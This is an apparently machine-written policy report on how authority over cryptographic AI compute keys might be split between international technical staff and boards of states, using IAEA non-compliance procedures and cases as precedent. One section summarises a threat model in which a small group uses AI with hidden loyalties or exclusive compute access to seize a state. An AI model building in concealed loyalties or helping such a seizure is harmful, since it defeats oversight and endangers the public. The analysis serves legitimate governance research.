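# Dividing control of AI compute keys between international technical staff and boards of states

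## What are compute keys, and what would it mean to divide authority over them?

Compute refers to the specialized chips and data centers that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A compute key is a cryptographic secret that someone would have to use before a group of those chips could run, or could run above a set limit. The idea comes from research on AI governance. Since 2024, several groups have described chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission. These researchers have worked out the chip in some detail but have mostly left open who the authority would be. If states ever agreed to control such keys together, they would probably do it through an international organization. They would then have to decide whether to give authority over the keys to its impartial technical staff, a board of member states, or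 some combination of the two.

Developers build the most capable ("frontier") models by running enormous numbers of calculations on many chips at once. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training compute grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which it equates with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. One such supercomputer therefore uses a few hundred thousand advanced chips.

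Hardware on that scale is hard to hide because it draws so much power, and few suppliers can make it. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced generations of chips in 2023, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to regulate because anyone who has a copy can make another. But compute may become harder to regulate too, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips and to spread training over ordinary internet connections. Ansari counts both among the main threats to governing AI through compute.

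### How a chip could need permission

The designs use digital signatures. The holder of a private key, a long secret number, can attach a signature to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature but cannot forge one. CNAS, a Washington think tank, introduced the general concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms" (CNAS 2024), and researchers there and at the RAND research institute outlined a version called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024) then worked out the simplest form of offline licensing that might run on existing chips.

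In that design a regulator writes a small file, the license, and signs it with a private key. The file specifies one chip, a license serial number and an allowance in clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. Petrie's sample license grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is about eight days of work at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) contains the matching public key. When the chip starts up, the firmware checks that the signature is genuine, that the license is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then records the serial number, loads the allowance into a meter and counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another license. The chip does not need a network connection, because the owner can carry the file to the machine.

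The license has to expire because an authority can't rely on a "stop" command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. The owner can't stop the authority from withholding a renewal, so the authority can stop the chip by letting its license run out.

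A firmware scheme also has a second key, which the chip maker uses to sign the firmware. Anyone who holds it can produce firmware that ignores licenses, so even if states divided the licensing key, one company could still bypass the licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) reduces this problem by putting the public key into the circuitry, inside thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across the chip. Each block generates a random number and shuts down the piece of essential logic it controls unless the authority signs that number. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip.

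Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, called flexHEG, which seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Such a device could require a license, and it could also enforce general rules, such as forbidding training runs above a certain size without a safety test. The difference matters for preventing abuse because an authority can grant a license to one owner and refuse it to another, while a rule would generally bind every owner. Petrie and colleagues list possible holders of these powers, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states, and warn that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

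Designers also disagree about what should happen when a license expires. Petrie's 2024 firmware design halts the chip. RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, cuts performance to 1 percent. Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback list of computations that are always allowed, which they compare to a bill of rights, but they warn that errors in the list would be very hard to correct later. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues against full shutdown because many threats do not call for it and it disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes slowing AI work by degrees instead.

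### What exists in 2026

Many of the parts exist, but no one has assembled them into a complete system. The H100 already verifies that its firmware is genuine, blocks a return to older versions, contains identity keys that Nvidia fuses in at manufacture, and counts its own operations. Intel has sold a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features by license. Petrie estimated in 2024, from public documents, that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and that deployment within a year was possible.

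Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of work by leading chip firms, followed by four more years before enough chips carried the mechanism. The two timetables conflict less than they seem to, because Petrie's quick version would slow down smugglers, while the longer figures are for protection built into the hardware itself. Ansari gave the lowest rating, "speculative", to the mechanism closest to this report's subject, in which several parties must all sign before a large training run begins. No prototype of it exists, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what happens when one of them fails to respond.

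No international body holds compute keys, and none is about to. The closest pending legislation is a US bill, the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are and would not require a license to run them. It would require exporters to check whether advanced chips have been diverted, using methods such as inspections or timed signals between a chip and trusted servers. In November 2026, negotiators were still considering it for the annual defense bill (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Even this more modest step is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's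 Doubts*).

### The fear of concentrated power

Some advocates of compute controls want to stop smugglers or terrorists, while others worry about the people who own the chips legally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a very small group could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. It starts from the premise that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to administer, and that these people's ability to refuse limits what a leader can do. AI systems that replace them would remove that limit.

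Forethought describes three routes by which this could happen. Institutions might adopt AI that is openly loyal to their leader. Developers might build in a loyalty that nobody else can detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover. Compute bears most directly on exclusive access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could have enough compute to run millions or billions of copies of an AI that works as efficiently as a human brain, and senior figures in the project would have a large say in what those copies worked on. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, which is well beyond what existed when it published the argument in April 2025.

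As a remedy, Forethought proposes spreading authority within companies, between companies and governments, and between countries. For sharing authority between countries, it cites the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 pact between Britain and the United States on atomic weapons. It does not propose an international compute key, but such a key could serve that purpose. If a very large run needed a signature from outside the project, a chief executive or president could not start it in secret on licensed chips.

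A key would do much less about the other two routes. A model can go through every licensing step and still have a hidden loyalty, and the chip cannot detect what its output is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, where the hardware cannot detect whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Whoever held the only key could keep their own chips running and let everyone else's stop, which is close to the situation the key was meant to prevent. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because it would create a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would not accept. This objection has led to interest in dividing the key between international technical staff and boards of states, the two kinds of body that international organizations already use to divide power.

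### Four tasks inside the word "authority"

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organization, whose duty is to the organization rather than to their home states. A governing board is made up of representatives of member states and makes the organization's decisions between meetings of the full membership. Either body could be captured, meaning controlled or steadily influenced by an interest it is supposed to balance or be independent of. For example, a secretariat might come to depend on the AI companies it inspects, or a board might follow its most powerful member.

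The question of whether technical staff or boards of states should have "authority" over compute covers several jobs. Suppose a data center's license covers training runs of up to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the owner applies to do one three times as large.

Someone has to find out how many chips are on the site, how much computing its earlier runs used, and how the resulting models did on safety tests. Inspectors could collect this information in person, partly from signed usage records that the chips produce. They would then deliver a finding, a statement of what the evidence shows, such as that the last run used 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

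A finding must be followed by a determination, which is a formal decision about what the finding amounts to. Exceeding the limit by 20 percent, for example, could be a breach of the license or a result of vague wording about which operations count. A panel of experts, the head of the secretariat, or the board could make the determination. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, staff make findings and a board of 35 states makes determinations.

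Even when a breach is clear, the organization still has to decide how to respond. It might refuse the new run, allow it with inspectors present, or allow it because refusal would give an advantage to a less careful competitor. These choices trade one state's interests against another's, which is the usual argument for letting states make them, although a rule agreed in advance could decide routine applications without a meeting.

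Someone also has to carry out the decision by generating and delivering the license. That could be the secretariat's engineers or a national regulator. Petrie would let chip makers distribute approved licenses from their existing servers but give them no say in the decision, since a company that sells chips has reasons not to refuse its customers.

Technical designs have begun to separate facts from judgment too. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a scheme in which the people an AI agent affects use a special currency to vote on how much compute it gets. One part of the verifier attests to what the agent did, another judges whether that counts as harm, and the judgment can be challenged. The scheme is only a distant guide to an international one because the paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, the kind that motivates compute keys.

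### How a key differs from a vote

A board's resolution takes effect only if governments stop shipments, freeze accounts or send inspectors, and each government can delay or decline. A license takes effect without that cooperation. Chandra and colleagues write that the decision and its enforcement "become a single artifact". Signing a license completes two of the four tasks at once, deciding what follows and carrying it out.

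The chip checks that signature but has no information about how the decision to sign was made. If the board approves the larger training run by 20 votes to 15 but the staff who hold the only key decline to sign, the run does not start. If the board rejects the run and an engineer signs anyway, it goes ahead. In both cases the holder of the key makes the decision, even though the organization's charter might give it to the board.

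When a board cannot agree on a resolution, things usually stay as they were. With expiring licenses, however, the chips switch off once their allowance runs out, unless the organization has adopted a different default rule for what happens when the board does not decide. Longer licenses would give a slow board more time to agree, but they would also give a bad actor more time to use the chips, since the authority cannot reliably recall a license after issuing it.

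The security-block design could also require more signatures than any committee could review. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which makes two billion licenses a day. A machine would have to sign them under standing instructions, and much of the power would lie with whoever could change those instructions. A treaty that gave the board "the key" would therefore also need to settle who ran that machine.

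Unlike a vote, a key can be stolen or lost. Someone who copied it could issue unlimited licenses, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places to protect against destruction, and requiring several independent parties to act together to protect against theft. One way to meet the second requirement is a threshold scheme, which splits a key into shares and requires at least a set number of them to use it.

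A key works automatically only on chips designed to depend on it. Even then, owners might stockpile licenses, or a government might seize a data center and have its engineers tamper with the hardware. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to manufacture chips could gradually leave the arrangement by making unrestricted ones. If a state did so, an organization holding the keys would have to rely on resolutions and whichever members were willing to act on them.

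## How do the IAEA's rules divide work between inspectors, Director General and Board?

The IAEA's inspectors make findings, the Director General heads the staff and reports to the Board of Governors, and the Board makes determinations. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) points out that the IAEA has more experience with violations than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Yet its rules for dealing with a violation fill only a few paragraphs, some of which conflict, and it has always had to rely on resolutions and willing members.

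Most of the rules come from the IAEA Statute, which is the organization's charter, and the IAEA's model safeguards agreement. Governments began signing the Statute in October 1956. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping that verify that a state has not turned peaceful nuclear material into weapons. Each of these states signs its own safeguards agreement. The model for all of them is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

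### From a measurement to a vote

A case can begin with a gap in a plant's uranium accounts. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520 left, so if inspectors measure 518, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may come from imprecise instruments or residue in the pipes, so the inspectors also calculate a margin of error. Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification is a statement of the amount of material unaccounted for in one area over one period, with the limits of its accuracy. This is a finding in the strict sense, because it leaves open why the gap exists and whether the state has broken any rule.

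In practice, according to Findlay, inspectors first try to resolve a problem on the spot with the plant's operator or national officials. If that fails, they brief a section head in Vienna, who refers the matter to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. By then, a team assigned to the country has usually begun comparing the inspection results with satellite images, published information and intelligence from other governments. The Deputy Director General, whose post does not appear in the Statute, decides whether the evidence is strong enough to take to the Director General.

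Even this early stage involves judgment. In the North Korean case, inspectors first found a gap of 60 grams, below the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. Safeguards staff debated at length whether to tell the Director General, then did so.

Under the Statute, the Director General must pass any report of non-compliance to the Board. In practice, Directors General often try to settle the matter first. They may summon the state's ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital. This lets a state correct an innocent mistake without public embarrassment, and it protects the IAEA if its staff are wrong. It also allows one official to delay the Board's first formal look at a case.

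Experts disagree about whether the Director General can choose whether to report non-compliance. According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016), the IAEA's legal office advised in 2003 that the Director General could decide whether and when to report it, and whether to use the word at all. John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, argues in *Defining Noncompliance* that the inspectors decide whether the facts warrant a finding of non-compliance and that the Director General must transmit their report. The wording of the Statute favors Carlson, since it says the Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report". In practice, the IAEA has followed the legal office, which can point to the looser wording of INFCIRC/153, where the Director General reports "relevant information".

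Once a case reaches the Board, technical staff brief the governors, who represent member states, and answer their questions. The accused state can attend and reply. If it has a seat on the Board, nothing in Article VI of the Statute prevents it from voting on its own case. Governors try to reach consensus and vote only when they can't. They often ask for more inspections and another report, which they can consider at their next regular meeting, in March, June, September or December. Neither the Statute nor INFCIRC/153 sets a deadline for a decision.

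If the Board finds non-compliance, the Statute requires it to call on the state to correct the problem "forthwith". It must also report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, although the Statute sets no deadline for that report. The Board's own penalties are weak. It can cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and recommend that member states suspend the offender's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

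A case therefore moves forward only if someone acts at every stage. If no one acts, the state carries on as before, whereas under an expiring compute license it would lose access to compute unless someone renewed the license.

### Seats for the most advanced states

Article VI fills the Board's 35 seats in two ways. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members it ranks as "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing "source materials". It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight regions, such as Latin America and the Far East, not represented among the ten. In practice this adds three states, for a total of 13 designated seats.

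The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Twenty seats follow regional quotas, from five for Latin America down to one for the Far East, and two go to wider groupings of regions. A state that wins one of the 20 quota seats can't win another for the following term. Designated states serve for only a year, but the Board can redesignate them indefinitely as long as it ranks them among the most advanced. The Statute contains no measure of advancement, such as a count of reactors. The sitting Board decides the ranking, and the states that benefit from it take part in the decision.

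Each Board member, whether designated or elected, has one vote and no veto. Decisions on the size of the budget require a two-thirds majority, but most other questions need only a majority of those present and voting. The Board can decide, by simple majority, to require two-thirds for other kinds of question. If all 35 members voted yes or no, the 13 designated states would need five elected members to vote with them to reach a majority of 18. Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed, and the Board once found a state in non-compliance with only 17 votes in favor.

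The Statute does not explain the formula, but its other articles suggest a reason for it. In the 1950s, the founders expected the IAEA to supply nuclear material as well as inspect it. Under Article IX, members could hand over plutonium and enriched uranium, which the Agency would store and distribute to approved projects. It had to protect its stocks against "forcible seizure" and spread them out so that no country or region held too much. Under Article VII, its staff includes guards. The Board would decide how recipients could use the material.

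That plan could work only if the few countries with nuclear technology took part, and designated seats gave them lasting influence over what they supplied. The Statute made the same offer to countries that produced "source materials", meaning natural uranium and thorium. Its rules for entering into force reflect a similar dependence, since at least 18 states had to ratify it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The regional seats kept a group of rich northern countries from taking every designated place. States creating a board for AI compute would face a similar bargain with the countries that make the chips.

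The plan to store material is also the closest the IAEA's founders came to giving an international body something like a compute key. Staff would have had physical custody of the material, while states decided who received it. The founders expected supply projects to be the IAEA's main activity, but this never happened, and the NPT turned the agency mainly into an inspector.

The seat formula has proved hard to change. Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, printed a version of the Statute with nine top technology seats, one fewer than today. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board, but it is not in force because too few members have accepted it. Article XVIII also requires two-thirds of all members to accept an amendment through their own constitutional procedures. With the 164 members the IAEA had in 2015, that would have meant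 110 national acceptances, and a government that made no decision would have had the same effect as one that refused.

### Staff who take instructions only from inside

Article VII protects the staff from pressure from individual governments. The Director General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any source outside the Agency, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. The Director General is supposed to put competence and integrity first when hiring, but must also consider members' contributions and recruit from a wide range of countries.

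Yet the same article places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval. It also writes the regulations on how the IAEA hires, pays and dismisses staff. Each year the Director General prepares a first draft of the budget, and the Board submits the budget to the General Conference.

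The two halves of Article VII are legally compatible because the Board is part of the Agency. An instruction to the Director General to drop an inquiry would be external, and so improper, if it came from a foreign minister, but internal if a majority of the Board adopted it as a resolution. The Statute gives inspectors the job of verifying a state's accounts, which implies that the Board should not do it for them. But it has no rule on whether the Board could order the Director General to rewrite a report or leave something out.

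States also have some say over who inspects them. Under paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must obtain a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there, and if the state objects, the IAEA must propose someone else. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board. This lets a government avoid an inspector it dislikes without challenging that person's work.

The Board in turn depends on the Agency's staff. It has no other inspectors, and under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 it bases its decision on what the Director General reports. Some governments have intelligence services that can fill gaps in the reports, but most of the smaller members have little to check the Secretariat's account against.

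### Who finds non-compliance?

Article XII.C of the Statute appears to give the same decision to both the inspectors and the Board. Inspectors are responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" and must report any non-compliance they discover. The Board must then call on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". The founders wrote this article for the supply projects, and the IAEA only later applied it to all safeguards agreements, which may explain why it does not quite fit them.

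After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Iran used the ambiguity to argue that the report had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's Safeguards Department, rejects this argument in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He points out that the Director General had already reported that Iran had breached "its obligation to comply" with its agreement, which amounts to non-compliance.

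Other readings also give the Board the final decision. Carlson describes a two-step process in which inspectors report what they consider non-compliance and the Board decides whether the facts amount to it. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) likewise treats the inspectors' report as the first instance and places the authority to determine non-compliance in the IAEA as a whole. The IAEA wrote in an explanatory booklet that the governors would report a suspected violation once satisfied that there was "a case to answer". This is the most natural reading of Article XII.C, because its reference to what the Board "finds" would be pointless if the inspectors' view were binding.

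The model agreement then adds tests that differ from the one in the Statute:

| Provision | What the Board or Agency must conclude | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article XII.C | Non-compliance has occurred. | The Board must call for a remedy and report to the Security Council. |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 18 | Some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification. | The Board can tell the state to act without delay, even during a legal dispute. |
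| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 | The Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion to nuclear weapons. | The Board "may" report to the Security Council and take the Statute's other measures. |
| Statute, Article III.B.4 | A question has arisen that falls within the Security Council's powers. | The Agency must notify the Security Council. |

The Board can use paragraph 18 before it has settled the larger question. It did so in November 2022, when it decided that it was essential and urgent for Iran to take certain steps (IAEA 2023). Findlay suggests that Article III.B.4 could help in cases where there is strong suspicion but no conclusive evidence.

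Paragraph 19 makes the largest difference because it lets the Board act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material. Suppose a state refuses to let inspectors into a building where they suspect it is enriching uranium. The inspectors can't show that it has diverted any material, but they can report that they can't rule it out, and the Board could act on that report.

According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, the negotiators wanted this result because they thought the IAEA would rarely be able to prove diversion, and they did not want the lack of proof to leave the Board powerless. Carlson relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants wrote for the US government in 1984. Participants and experts from other countries reviewed it, but the official records are not public, so outsiders can't easily check the history against them.

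A test this broad could catch innocent states, since no inspector can be certain that nothing has gone missing. Paragraph 19 therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Carlson adds that the Board can't treat a use of material as diversion just because it doesn't know the purpose, and that the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not. But if a state refuses to cooperate at all, he considers the refusal enough for a finding of non-compliance.

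The word "may" in paragraph 19 has caused a further disagreement. Findlay takes it to mean that safeguards agreements give the Board flexibility that the Statute does not. Carlson argues that the negotiators meant only to confirm that the Board could act on suspicion. In his view, the Board can choose whether to find non-compliance, but once it does, the Statute requires it to report to the Security Council. His reading makes the agreements consistent with the Statute, although the text of paragraph 19 alone probably favors Findlay's.

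The accused state can't appeal to arbitrators against a decision that the Board, a political body, makes under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 22 sends most disputes over a safeguards agreement to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides, but it excludes the Board's findings under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes because of them.

Paragraph 19 also weakens Iran's argument for future cases. The Board needs relevant information from the Director General, which requires a finding by the staff, but it doesn't need the inspectors to have reached a legal conclusion about that finding.

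### How much discretion should the Board have?

Goldschmidt complains that the Board has treated similar conduct differently. He cites South Korea and Egypt, which failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. The Board made no formal finding against either, partly for what he considers political reasons. If the Board can overlook clear breaches by some states, others can claim that it applies the Statute selectively.

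Goldschmidt proposes that whenever the Director General sent the Board a special report on safeguards in one state, it would count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly stated otherwise in it. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding if circumstances did not warrant one. It could also report a breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it did with Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons program and agreed to give it up. Goldschmidt uses that case to show that a report need not lead to punishment.

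One objection is that the staff might respond by writing fewer special reports. They could instead mention breaches in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which covers all states and gives less detail. Goldschmidt thinks this is unlikely because the staff would not risk hiding something that later turned out to be part of a secret program.

Findlay's account of 2003 gives some reason for doubt. The United States wanted the Director General to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran because it expected the word to trigger a report to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want that finding then. The Director General sought legal advice and wrote of "breaches" instead, and the Secretariat did not use "non-compliance" in any later case up to 2016. Using the word by default in every special report would probably attract more pressure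 than there was over this one report.

Carlson shares Goldschmidt's concern about politics but calls his approach "rigid" and argues that the Statute requires the Board to use its judgment. Inspectors find many small errors. If each counted as non-compliance, the Security Council would receive cases with no bearing on international peace, and the term "non-compliance" would lose its force.

Carlson would reserve the term for breaches that have actual or potential significance for nuclear weapons. The Board would consider whether the hidden work involved enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, whether the state had lied about it, whether the breaches formed a pattern, and whether the state had obstructed inspectors. He wants the Board to adopt guidelines on these points to make its decisions more predictable. Goldschmidt could reply that sending a case to the Security Council only for information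 takes little of the Council's time, but this would not address Carlson's worry about the term itself.

Findlay doubts that guidelines or definitions would help much, because governments would argue about how to apply them in the difficult cases, where a state's conduct is suspicious but not conclusive. He wants the Board to be free to find diplomatic solutions that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. He also thinks that leaving the declaration to the Board protects the staff, who can report the evidence and keep their reputation for neutrality while governments take responsibility for the accusation. He acknowledges the drawbacks, since governments with competing interests make the final judgment and every case so far has caused political controversy.

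Goldschmidt, Carlson and Findlay are closer in practice than their arguments suggest, since all three accept that the Board can decide not to declare non-compliance even after the staff deliver a damaging report. They differ mainly over how hard it should be for the Board to do that quietly. Goldschmidt's rule would force the governors to set aside a report that already carried the label "non-compliance", and Carlson's guidelines would give critics a list of factors to check the decision against. Findlay would rely more on the judgment of well-informed governors and on publishing more of the inspectors' findings.

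Australia suggested guidelines to the Board in 2004, and some members continued to discuss them informally. In 2022, Carlson was still recommending that the IAEA and its members agree on what non-compliance means.

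## What has the IAEA Board done with its inspectors' findings?

The Board has formally found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Iraq had just lost a war in 1991, and Romania's new government itself asked for an investigation in 1992, so neither case tested the Board much. The other four cases did, as did South Korea and Egypt, where staff reported undeclared nuclear work but the Board did not find non-compliance. The table lists the main decisions and how long each came after the staff report or event that led to it.

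| State | What staff reported | What the Board did | For–against–abstaining | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | March 1993: it refused access to two suspected waste sites | 1 April 1993: found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council | 28–2–4 | 2 days |
| North Korea | December 2002: it expelled the inspectors | 12 February 2003: found further non-compliance and reported it | 31–0–2 | 6 weeks |
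| Libya | February 2004: it had run a secret weapons program | 10 March 2004: found non-compliance and reported it for information | No vote | 3 weeks |
| South Korea | November 2004: undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | November 2004: expressed serious concern | No vote | 2 weeks |
| Egypt | February 2005: undeclared material and experiments | March 2005: discussed the report | No vote | 2 weeks |
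| Iran | November 2003: breaches of its agreement | 24 September 2005: found non-compliance | 22–1–12 | 22 months |
| Iran | The same breaches | 4 February 2006: reported Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | 27 months |
| Syria | May 2011: a bombed building was very likely a reactor | 9 June 2011: found non-compliance and reported it | 17–6–11 | 16 days |
| Iran | 31 May 2025: undeclared material and activities at three sites | 12 June 2025: found non-compliance | 19–3–11 | 12 days |
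| Iran | 12 November 2025: inspectors had lost track of its uranium | 20 November 2025: demanded information and access | 19–3–12 | 8 days |
| Iran | The findings of May 2025 | 10 June 2026: restated the 2025 finding | 21–3–10 | 12 months |
| Iran | The findings of May 2025 | 9 September 2026: reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | 15 months |

The Board usually responds within weeks, because staff reports tend to arrive shortly before its quarterly meetings. All the long delays involve Iran. The table excludes the time staff spend investigating before they report, which was about three years for Syria.

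### North Korea and the American satellite images

In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material, and inspectors took samples to check it. According to an IAEA fact sheet, analysis of the samples suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared. The inspectors could not determine from the samples where it was.

The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two buildings that were missing from North Korea's list. An account on a United Nations website describes both as the kind usually used to store nuclear waste, with trees and other camouflage to hide their purpose. Waste samples would have helped the inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated. North Korea refused to let them in, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix demanded a special inspection, a procedure for gaining access to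 places a state has not declared.

A former IAEA official, interviewed for the US national laboratory PNNL, recalled staff showing the governors the images. The governors saw the waste area, then earth and grass covering it, then trees. That was enough for the Board to endorse Blix's demand on 25 February.

The IAEA had no satellites, so the Board saw only the satellite images that the United States chose to share. But the inspectors had already found the plutonium discrepancy in their own samples, so the Board did not have to rely on American evidence alone. Inspectors of AI compute would probably also depend on states to find undeclared data centers.

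North Korea had until 31 March to let the inspectors in. Blix reported to the Board on 30 March. According to a United Nations document, the Board found non-compliance two days later and decided to report it to the Security Council. The Independent reported that China and Libya voted against. Libya had its own secret nuclear program, which it admitted a decade later. The Independent suggested at the time that the referral might only expose how little pressure other countries could put on North Korea.

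The Security Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and the United States negotiated a deal with it in 1994. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and the Board reported it to the Council again. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) records that nobody voted against this second resolution and only Cuba and Russia abstained. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The Board had acted quickly and by large majorities both times, so delay by the Board can't explain the outcome.

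### Iran, 2003 to 2006

The Acronym Institute's list of governors for 2002–2003 includes Iran, so Iran was on the Board when the Director General first reported on its undeclared nuclear work in June 2003. In a fuller report that November, he chose the word "breaches" over "non-compliance". He described hidden enrichment and plutonium work going back to the 1980s, and stated that inspectors had so far found no evidence linking this work to weapons.

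The Board deplored the breaches without a vote but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment and to follow the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. In August 2005, Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The next month, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Venezuela voted against, and 12 members abstained, including Russia and China. The Board had known about most of the breaches for almost two years. The larger change since 2003 was that Iran had become less willing to hold back its program while it negotiated.

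Even then, the Board put off the report to the Security Council and said it would decide the timing and content later. In February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment research, the Board voted to send the report. This time Russia and China voted in favor, while Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Syria was secretly building what inspectors later judged to be a reactor.

After the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This referral led to more sustained pressure than any other the Board has made since 1993. Inspectors also lost access at about the same time. Iran's first period of voluntary cooperation under the Additional Protocol ended in February 2006, according to the IAEA Director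 General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025).

In *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) argue that the Board's action still helped the investigation, because member states gave the IAEA more resources and better information. If so, it also made the staff more dependent on what governments chose to tell them, just as they lost some of their means of checking that information in Iran.

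### Syria, 2011

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The United States gave the IAEA intelligence about the site in April 2008. Inspectors visited that June and found particles of industrially processed uranium. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site and refused most further access.

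In May 2011 the Director General concluded that a destroyed building in Syria was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance at its next meeting, but only 17 of the 35 members supported the resolution, and Russia and China voted against it.

The Board's determination on Syria was its most contested and relied most on inference. The reactor no longer existed, so the inspectors could not examine it, and Syria's refusal to cooperate kept them from resolving the remaining doubt. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

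### South Korea, Egypt and Libya

In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in 1982 without telling the IAEA. The experiments involved only about 0.2 grams of uranium and 0.7 grams of plutonium, but some of the uranium was enriched to 77 percent, not far below the 90 percent usual in weapons. The Director General called the failures a matter of serious concern. The Board's chair summed up the discussion in similar terms and noted the small quantities and the lack of any sign that the experiments had continued. The Board did not pass a resolution or report South Korea to the Security Council.

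Egypt's case ended much the same way a few months later. The country had failed to declare some uranium and a series of experiments in which scientists irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium. Staff reported this as a matter of concern, and the Board discussed it without making a finding.

Libya's breaches were far more serious. It had bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But in December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program, and then helped the inspectors document it. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation, and reported the case to the Security Council for information. The Council welcomed Libya's decision and imposed no penalty.

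### Do the facts explain the difference in treatment?

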